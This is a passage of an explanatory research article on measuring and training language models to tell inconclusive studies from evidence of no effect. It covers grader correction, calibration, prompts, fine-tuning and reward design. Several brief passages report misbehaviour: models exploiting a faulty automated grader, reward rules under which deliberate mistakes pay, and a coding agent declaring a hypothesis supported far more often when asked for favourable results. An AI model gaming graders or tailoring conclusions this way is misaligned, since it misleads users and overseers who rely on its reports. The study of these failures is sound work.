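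Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a score with these human labels. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

Suppose the grader flags 70% of false absence claims, passes 95% of sound answers, and flags 18% of a model's answers to inconclusive trials. The estimated false absence rate is (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 20%. Lee and colleagues also give an interval for the corrected rate, and this interval accounts for the limited number of human labels.

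Comparing two models is riskier because the grader may make different errors on each, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the grader caught only 40% of another model's false absence claims, it would flag just 12% of that model's answers, even if the true rate were also 20%. This could easily happen when the grader and the model come from the same company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The tester should therefore estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

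### Score both errors

Four measures cover what the test is for:

- **False absence rate:** the share of inconclusive trials for which the model says that the effect is absent or too small to matter.
- **Missed absence rate:** the share of ruled-out trials that the model calls inconclusive.
- **Pair score:** the share of pairs in which the model gets both trials right.
- **Calibration:** how well the probabilities that the model states match how often the statements are true.

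The table applies the first three to 100 pairs, so there are 100 ruled-out trials and 100 inconclusive ones. It assumes that no answers were unclear.

| Model | Ruled-out trials right | Inconclusive trials right | Accuracy | Missed absence rate | False absence rate | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "inconclusive" | 0 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "no effect" | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
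| Model X | 80 | 70 | 75% | 20% | 30% | 50% to 70% |
| Model Y | 55 | 95 | 75% | 45% | 5% | 50% to 55% |

A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% for accuracy but zero on pairs. Models X and Y have the same accuracy, but Model X makes six times as many false claims of absence as Model Y.

Model X's pair score depends on how its errors are spread across the pairs. If the score is 50%, the model gave both trials the same verdict in the other half of the pairs, as if their precision didn't matter. If the score is 70%, the model got both trials wrong in 20 pairs, calling the precise trial inconclusive and the imprecise one proof of no effect. A model that takes a high p-value as evidence of absence would make both of these errors on Trials A and B. Testers should therefore also count the pairs in which a model gets both trials wrong.

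Someone choosing a model may care more about one error than the other. If a false absence claim does three times as much harm as a missed absence, Model X's weighted error total is 3 × 30 + 20, or 110, and Model Y's is 60. Always answering "inconclusive" gives a total of 100, which is lower than Model X's, although it tells the user nothing. A weighted total should therefore appear next to the pair score, especially if developers plan to use the total as a training reward.

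### What wording can show about confidence

An answer's wording can show whether the model gave a verdict and which one, but it is much less useful for measuring the model's confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the term "decisiveness" for how certain a statement sounds to a reader, and scores how well it matches the model's own confidence. Researchers usually estimate that confidence by asking the model the same question many times and checking how often its answers agree.

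Counting hedging words is a poor substitute for reading the answer. On the underpowered null result, Balani and Panda's model averaged 1.6 hedging words both when 13% of its answers were wrong and when all of them were wrong.

A grader can learn little more from which hedge a model chose. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) measured how confident 13 models were when they used each hedge, across 11 data sets. Models had similar levels of confidence when they used different hedges, and their confidence when using the same hedge could vary by task. Most models ranked the hedges fairly consistently across tasks, but largely because the rankings included sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.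 A grader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but shouldn't treat "probably" and "possibly" as points on a scale.

Readers don't assign exact values to hedges either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer could express. The average range was 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than the other groups did, so a rubric tested only in English may not work in other languages.

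For the fourth measure, the tester needs to ask for a number. Suppose the abstract adds that effects of similar drugs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tester asks for the probability that this drug's effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction. The right answers are 88% for Trial A and over 99.9% for Trial B. A model that says 95% for both has not taken precision into account. With enough trials, the tester can also use the Brier score to compare the stated probabilities with the true effects. When a pair reuses one estimate, the tester needs to draw a new true effect for the second trial from the posterior for that trial's precision. Otherwise even perfect probabilities would look wrong.

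Models are often bad at stating such numbers. In Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of 23 fairly small models, stated percentages were the least accurate measure of confidence compared. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analysed 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions. Models mostly chose from a few high percentages, which for many models were unrelated to whether the answer was right. Agreement between a model's repeated answers was a good guide to whether they were right.

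However, agreement across repeated answers doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. A model can answer "no effect" to Trial A ten times out of ten and be wrong every time. It should instead be sure that the trial is inconclusive, so testers should ask separately how sure the model is of its verdict and how probable a worthwhile effect is.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can also mislead. To calculate it, the tester groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If Model X gave 75% confidence for every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, because it gets 75% right. But those confidence scores would not help a user tell its good answers from its bad ones. Müller and colleagues recommend plotting the results as well. The Brier score, where lower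 is better, also helps because it would be 0.19 for Model X but 0.165 for a model that gave 90% confidence for half its verdicts and 60% for the rest, and was right that often in each half.

### Apply the same standards to the test

A model that makes no false absence claims on 100 inconclusive trials could still have a true error rate of about 3%, by the rule of three. The 100 trials need to be different, because repeated answers to the same abstract tend to be right or wrong together. If the tester uses ten abstracts ten times each, and errors on the same abstract have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 answers give about as much information as 18 independent ones. A model with zero errors could then have a true error rate of about 15%.

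Comparisons between versions of a model also need intervals. Suppose false absence claims fall from 30 in 100 trials to 24 in a different 100 trials after a change to the system prompt. The interval for the change runs from 6 points worse to 18 points better, so reporting that the new prompt "made no difference" would be a false absence claim. Using the same trials for both versions would usually narrow the interval.

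Searching the results for patterns creates the opposite risk. Five subjects, four ranges of p-values and three kinds of user make 60 groups, and about three of them would differ significantly from the rest by chance alone. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% to 95% of the behaviour patterns reported by several automated search methods were false. If a model seems to make more mistakes about education trials, for example, the tester should write new test cases about education trials and check whether the pattern holds.

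### What the score leaves out

A good score shows that a model can answer one question about a short, clean abstract. In a long conversation, the trial may be many messages back and the user may have said several times that the drug doesn't work. The tester can reuse some of the pairs, putting each abstract near the start of a long conversation and asking about it at the end. If the pair score drops, the short test was too easy.

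Agents produce the numbers as well as the conclusion, so a test has to check both. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs for each prompt. When the prompt asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%. Checking only the estimates would have missed the prompt's effect on Claude Code's conclusions.

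Alizadeh and colleagues traced much of the change to missing decision rules. Under that prompt, Claude Code did not specify what result would count as support in 12 of its 20 plans, and it declared support in at least ten of those 12 runs. A test of agents should therefore grade the final report and record whether the agent wrote down a margin and a decision rule before it saw the results.

Real papers are harder to judge than simulated abstracts because they usually include a conclusion, which may be wrong, and have flaws that can make a narrow interval untrustworthy. The tester should add a smaller set of recent papers and have two statisticians independently judge each one by its intervals and the quality of the study. Showing the model each abstract with and without the stated conclusion would reveal whether it bases its answer on the numbers or repeats that conclusion.

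## Train the model to report null results correctly

No published study seems to have trained a model to make exactly this distinction in ordinary prose, calling Trial B "ruled out" and Trial A "inconclusive". The evidence comes from related tasks, such as declining to answer trivia questions, stating confidence and learning a user's preferences. Because this evidence is indirect, a developer should start with the least demanding method, measure both errors on paired trials, and move to a more demanding method only if the errors remain.

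### Why ordinary training may cause the errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) blames hallucination on the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will beat an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined scored answers this way.

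The argument applies to null results only if the answer key leaves out "inconclusive". If the key lists "inconclusive" for Trial A, right-or-wrong scoring rewards that answer like any other correct one. But if the key records only whether the drug works, "inconclusive" earns nothing, and the model scores better by guessing yes or no.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions from passages, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. With a right-or-wrong reward, the trained model answered 63% of questions correctly. Its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because it got more answers right. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have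 the same error at that accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 afterwards.

Preference training may add to the problem. Developers train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the assistant to score well with it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers and found that reward models consistently rated the same answer higher when it came with a higher confidence score, even if the answer was bad. Assistants also stated higher confidence after preference training.

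This is evidence about reward models, and only indirectly about the people whose ratings they learn from. The scores were also bare numbers, such as "Confidence: 9", rather than phrases like "the drug doesn't work". Hunsberger and colleagues found that confident explanations convince readers more, which makes it plausible that raters share the bias.

Neither pressure explains missed absences. "The trial rules out a worthwhile benefit" is a definite, confident answer, so both kinds of training should favour it. A developer who corrects only for overconfidence may therefore fail to reduce missed absences, or may make them more common.

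### Instructions

The easiest option is to change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In the tests described earlier, warnings about p-values and advice to answer "unknown" when unsure often reduced one error but increased the other.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

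p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty for a mistake is 3 points at a threshold of 75% (the 2025 preprint has 2, a misprint) and 9 points at 90%.

Later tests suggest that models respond far more to the invitation to abstain than to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should have made the models more cautious.

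The models' uncertainty about their own knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Moon also told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a later version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for mistakes grew, models' stated confidence stayed about the same and remained equally informative, but the models failed to act on it by abstaining.

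Prompts can still help. *I-CALM* (2026) used prompts that stated a reward for abstaining, gave guidance on when to abstain, and let models put a doubtful answer in a separate "best guess" field. GPT-5 mini moved many of its wrong answers there. GPT-4o mini also improved, but it stated at least 90% confidence in many of the wrong answers it still gave users.

For null results, this evidence favours an instruction that describes a comparison over one that asks for caution. For example:

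The model should compare the study's interval with the smallest effect that matters. If the whole interval is closer to zero than that effect, the model should report that the study rules out an effect that large. If the interval includes zero but also reaches that effect, the model should report that the study is inconclusive. If the model doesn't know the smallest effect that matters, it should report which effects the interval excludes.

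Nobody has tested this wording. Its likely weakness is that the model will learn the vocabulary without making the comparison, and so will call both Trial A and Trial B "inconclusive" more often.

### Make the model run the test

A developer can prevent that by having a program make the comparison. The model extracts the estimate, the interval and the smallest effect that matters, and passes them to a function. The function returns a verdict of "ruled out" or "inconclusive", along with the range of effects still possible. The model then writes the answer, and a second check confirms that its wording matches the verdict.

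*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, partly by having them classify invented proteins from a series of measurements. Models generally failed to follow the rule when they answered directly. Those that could reason first and run code did far better, and came close to the right probabilities even where no exact formula exists.

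*AutoDiscovery* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when a model updates its belief without a formula. The model strongly believed a hypothesis and then received new evidence. When the researchers asked for its updated belief, it answered 0.51, as if it had never held the earlier one. Combining the earlier belief with the new evidence by formula gave 0.74.

Moon also tried moving the decision out of the model. A program took each model's estimate of the probability that its answer was right, corrected it using questions with known answers, and let the answer through only if the result exceeded the threshold, so raising the threshold could not increase the number of answers. But when Moon made the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than offering "I abstain", because the corrected probabilities were inaccurate.

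Null results are an easier case, because the numbers the function needs are usually in the paper and don't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. The main risk is that the model copies them wrongly, as four of the seven models in Staudt's test did with the sample size. A program can catch many of these errors. The estimate of a difference should lie halfway between the ends of its interval, as Trial A's 1 point does between −6.8 and 8.8. For a ratio, the estimate should be the square root of the two ends multiplied together, as a risk ratio of 0.92 is for an interval from 0.52 to 1.63.

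The function can't check whether the study was sound, or whether the model invented a margin to get a clear answer. The developer should make the model state where the margin came from, and have the function return only the excluded effects when the margin has no source. The method also fails when an abstract reports "no significant difference" without numbers. The model should then answer that the abstract doesn't give enough information to tell.

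### Decide which answer to reward

The other methods change the model itself, so the developer has to decide what counts as a right answer. It could be the verdict that the current evidence supports or it could be the truth, and the two often differ. The developer knows the truth in a simulation and may learn it from a larger trial in real life.

Suppose that a developer simulates many drugs whose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among those whose trials look exactly like Trial A, 88% have an effect smaller than 5 points. If a correct verdict earns 1 and any other earns 0, the average rewards are:

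| Model's verdict on Trial A | Reward for matching the evidence | Reward for matching the truth |
|---|---|---|
| No effect large enough to matter | 0 | 0.88 |
| An effect large enough to matter | 0 | 0.12 |
| Inconclusive | 1 | 0 |

Rewarding only the truth penalizes the correct answer every time and gives a high reward for a false claim of absence. It also favours "no effect large enough to matter" for Trial B, so training doesn't encourage the model to check how precise a trial is.

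Penalising mistakes, as Kalai and colleagues propose, only partly fixes this. At a threshold of 90%, claiming no worthwhile effect after Trial A scores about −0.2 on average, so "inconclusive" scores higher, at 0. At 75%, the claim scores higher, at about 0.5. The result also depends on which drugs the developer simulates. If their effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, over 99% of those with a trial like Trial A have no worthwhile effect, and the claim scores above 0 even at the 90% threshold. Such a drug probably does little, but the model would be wrong to say that the trial had shown it.

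If the model must estimate the probability of a worthwhile effect, and the developer scores its estimates against the truth with a proper scoring rule, the best answer for Trial A is 12%. A developer should therefore score the model's probabilities against the truth, but reward its verdicts for matching the evidence.

Later trials are a less reliable source of truth than simulations. Researchers tend to run large trials of treatments that already look promising, so training data limited to null results that were followed by a large trial would overrepresent treatments that worked.

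### Fine-tuning on worked examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model good answers and adjusts it to make those answers more likely. For null results, each example would contain an abstract, the smallest effect that matters, a comparison of that effect with the interval, and a well-worded conclusion.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that examples can teach a model to weigh evidence. In the paper's task, an assistant recommends one of three flights, learns which one the user chose, and repeats this for five rounds. It has to infer what the user cares about, such as price or number of stops. An ideal assistant that applies Bayes' rule recommends the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

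Qiu and colleagues trained three models in two ways. In one, the examples showed an assistant that always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, the examples showed the ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on the true choices | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
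| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The Bayesian examples worked better in every case, even though many contained wrong answers. An all-knowing assistant gets the first flight right by using knowledge the model doesn't have, while the Bayesian assistant bases its guess on evidence the model has also seen. This supports training on the verdict that the evidence justifies.

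In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the recommendations and internal activity of the trained Gemma model. It made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after training on the true choices. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed, it usually leaned towards the ideal assistant's second choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences from both models' internal activity, and the model trained on the true choices held more information about those preferences than it used in its recommendations.

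Qiu and colleagues report that the models also improved at recommending hotels and at web shopping with real products, a task too complex for an exact Bayesian solution. But these tasks still involve inferring a person's tastes from their choices, and the model always has to pick something, so the results don't show that a model would learn to say that the evidence is inconclusive.

Other fine-tuning attempts show how the method can fail. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples in which the right decision depended on the stated threshold. The model did not consistently follow thresholds that were missing from its training, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test Moon set in advance, mainly because it often departed from the rule it had learned. A developer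 who trains a model with margins of 5 and 10 points should therefore test it with margins of 3 and 7, and with differently worded prompts.

Training on labelled abstracts may not help much either. *Can Large Language Models Discern Evidence for Scientific Hypotheses?* (2023) tested how well models could judge an abstract's bearing on a hypothesis. ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2, with no training on the task, scored about 0.5 out of 1, roughly the same as smaller models fine-tuned for it. These models are now old, so the result is little more than a reason to compare a fine-tuned model with a current one not fine-tuned for the task.

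Examples should teach the model to state the verdict and the range of possible effects, rather than rely on hedges such as "probably". Liu and Cohan tried to predict models' confidence from their hedges. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points when based on the same kind of task and 26 points when based on a different kind. A model that learns to use "may" correctly for drug trials could use it for a different level of confidence in economics.

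### Preference training

The reward model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. If the answers marked as better tend to be worded more confidently, the assistant will learn confident wording.

Leng and colleagues corrected this by changing the pairs. They made high-confidence and low-confidence copies of both a good answer and a bad one, then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence for the good answer and low confidence for the bad one. On a set of school mathematics problems, a Llama 3 model trained with the corrected reward model had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained in the usual way.

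Their second method keeps the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence, scores the answer, and compares that score with the recent average. If the model was confident, an above-average score raises the reward and a below-average score lowers it. This needs no new pairs, but it treats an above-average answer as if it were correct.

A developer could adapt the first method to null results by using the same two conclusions for Trials A and B. For Trial A, "The trial was too small to tell" would be the better answer and "The drug doesn't help enough to matter" the worse one. For Trial B, the second answer would be better. Each conclusion is then right half the time, so a reward model can't do well by always scoring one kind of wording higher.

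Human raters would need to see the interval and the verdict, or they may prefer whichever answer sounds more helpful. The assistant may also find wording that earns a high reward without informing the reader, such as a long list of limitations followed by "the drug had no effect". Leng and colleagues' results are about numerical confidence on questions with known answers, so it is unknown whether the approach improves conclusions about studies.

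### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores each answer, and the choice of score determines what the model learns. If the model states a probability, the developer should use a proper scoring rule, so that the model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate.

Suppose that the model believes there is a 30% chance that an effect is large enough to matter. Its expected penalties under the Brier score are:

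Stating 0%: 0.3 × 1² + 0.7 × 0² = 0.30

Stating 30%: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

Stating 50%: 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.7 × 0.5² = 0.25

The honest answer has the lowest penalty of the three, and rounding down to "no effect" has the highest. Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference, it would average 0.30 for stating 0% and 0.42 for stating 30%, so the model would learn to make false claims of absence.

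Damani and colleagues added the Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, the model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

a − (q − a)²

The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. If that answer has a probability p of being right, stating it with confidence p earns p² on average. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states 0% confidence avoids any calibration penalty, but it earns 0.

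This doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so a deliberate mistake would get a higher reward. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded.

There is a close connection to Kalai and colleagues' thresholds. Multiply their scores by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a mistake costs t, and suppose that a model with confidence q answers at every threshold below q. Adding up its scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives:

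Correct: q − q²/2

Wrong: −q²/2

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is Damani and colleagues' reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves more generally that a model can't increase its reward by misstating its confidence under any weighting that gives every threshold some weight.

The method worked well on the task that Damani and colleagues trained on. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the passages needed to answer it, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. The table compares the method with the right-or-wrong reward.

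| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

A calibration error of 0.21 on new tasks is much better than 0.46, but still large. The model trained with the calibration reward sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to one question. The calibration reward improved calibration more than instructions did. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 on that task even without the analysis.

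In Damani and colleagues' work, the stated probability is the chance that the answer is right. For null results, the developer also needs the probability that the effect is large enough to matter. One reward that covers both the verdict and the effect is:

v − (s − e)²

Here v is 1 if the verdict matches the evidence and 0 otherwise, s is the stated probability that the effect is large enough to matter, and e is 1 if the effect is that large and 0 if not. The model can't gain on one part by doing worse on the other. This reward is untested, but Igoe and colleagues used proper scoring rules in a similar way when training on biology hypotheses. The benefits carried over only partly to an area of biology left out of the training, so a developer shouldn't expect training on drug trials alone to fix a model's conclusions about schools or software.

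A simpler reward gives partial credit for "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, especially in larger models. If the credit is too high, a model can learn to abstain from everything, a collapse that Moon notes in earlier work. Training one model to follow whatever threshold the user states has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the threshold during training and failed, perhaps because the changing targets made a consistent strategy hard to learn.

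Agents that search need a reward for how they searched as well as for what they concluded. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent to propose answers and others to look for evidence against them. A language model scores each step on a scale from harmful to critical, and gives credit for steps that refute an unsupported answer or find an unmet condition. The outcome reward still depends on whether the final answer is right or wrong. An agent trained this way to report when a document is missing from a folder could earn the outcome reward by saying the document isn't there after a careless search, so the step scores should include how much of the folder the agent covered.

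Reinforcement learning is also the method most likely to teach the model to exploit a faulty grader. If the automated grader accepts "no effect" for even a small share of trials like Trial A, training will push the model towards whatever wording the grader accepts. The developer should have people check samples throughout training, because a grader that was accurate on the original model's answers may be inaccurate on the new ones.

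### What developers ask of their models

Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and use them in training. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. It also tells Claude to avoid false balance and to say plainly what is true where the evidence is clear. These instructions cover both errors, since the model should admit uncertainty about Trial A and give a plain answer about Trial B.

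The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also advises its models to mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. The ranking improves on scoring answers only as right or wrong because it places giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

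For null results, however, the ranking depends on whether "right" means true or supported by the evidence. If a grader judges by the truth, a confident "it doesn't work" after Trial A will rank first most of the time. If the grader judges by the evidence, "the trial was inconclusive" is the confident right answer. A developer who turns either company's rules into a reward must grade verdicts by the evidence.

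### Prevent over-correction

A model that has learned to avoid false absence claims may start hedging on settled questions. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, it might answer that studies haven't found a link but can't prove there isn't one, and that more research is needed. This answer is a missed absence, even though each part of it sounds careful.

The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is the most thoroughly studied case. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had received it were, if anything, slightly less likely to have an autism diagnosis. The hazard ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.02. If the study's assumptions hold, it rules out an increase in risk of more than about 2%, and other large studies agree. When a user asks whether the vaccine causes autism, a good answer starts with "No" and then gives the evidence.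 A study of any safe product would also leave room for a tiny increase, so that isn't a reason to single out vaccines.

Moon's results show how far over-correction can go. When the models had to answer every question, they were right 35% to 61% of the time, depending on the model. With the line offering "I abstain", they declined about nine questions in ten, even when the threshold was only 50%. Counting only wrong answers would have made this look like a great improvement.

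The mix of training examples is the main safeguard against a model that always answers "inconclusive". If 80% of the null results in training are inconclusive, a model can be right 80% of the time by giving that answer every time. Using equal numbers of inconclusive results and results that are evidence of no effect removes that advantage. The developer can also pair one trial of each kind and give part of the reward only when the model gets both right. A model that can't tell them apart, and answers "inconclusive" with probability x, gets both right with probability x × (1 − x), which is at most 25% and is zero if the model always hedges.

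The pairs should also include questions without numbers in the prompt, because people usually ask about vaccines that way. One example could ask whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Its partner could ask whether a new drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, when none of the 3,000 patients in its trials had one. By the rule of three, the trials rule out only rates above one in a thousand, so the answer to the second question is that nobody knows yet. If all the examples about drug safety had the same answer, the model could learn to answer based on the subject instead of reasoning about the evidence.

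Varied wording matters for the same reason. In their test of incomplete records, Min and colleagues described completeness in four ways: openly, in paraphrase, through the type of source, and with a misleading mention of a complete source other than the one shown. Training examples could similarly vary how they describe a trial's precision. Some abstracts would give the interval, others only the standard error, and a few would call a trial "large" although its interval is wide.

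Finally, the developer should mix in ordinary tasks unrelated to null results, so that the model keeps its other skills. Wording null results perfectly would be no improvement if the model misread more of the papers. In Damani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a short round of fine-tuning on 500 examples before reinforcement learning gave the best calibration. But accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% without that round, possibly because the model had forgotten some of what it knew.
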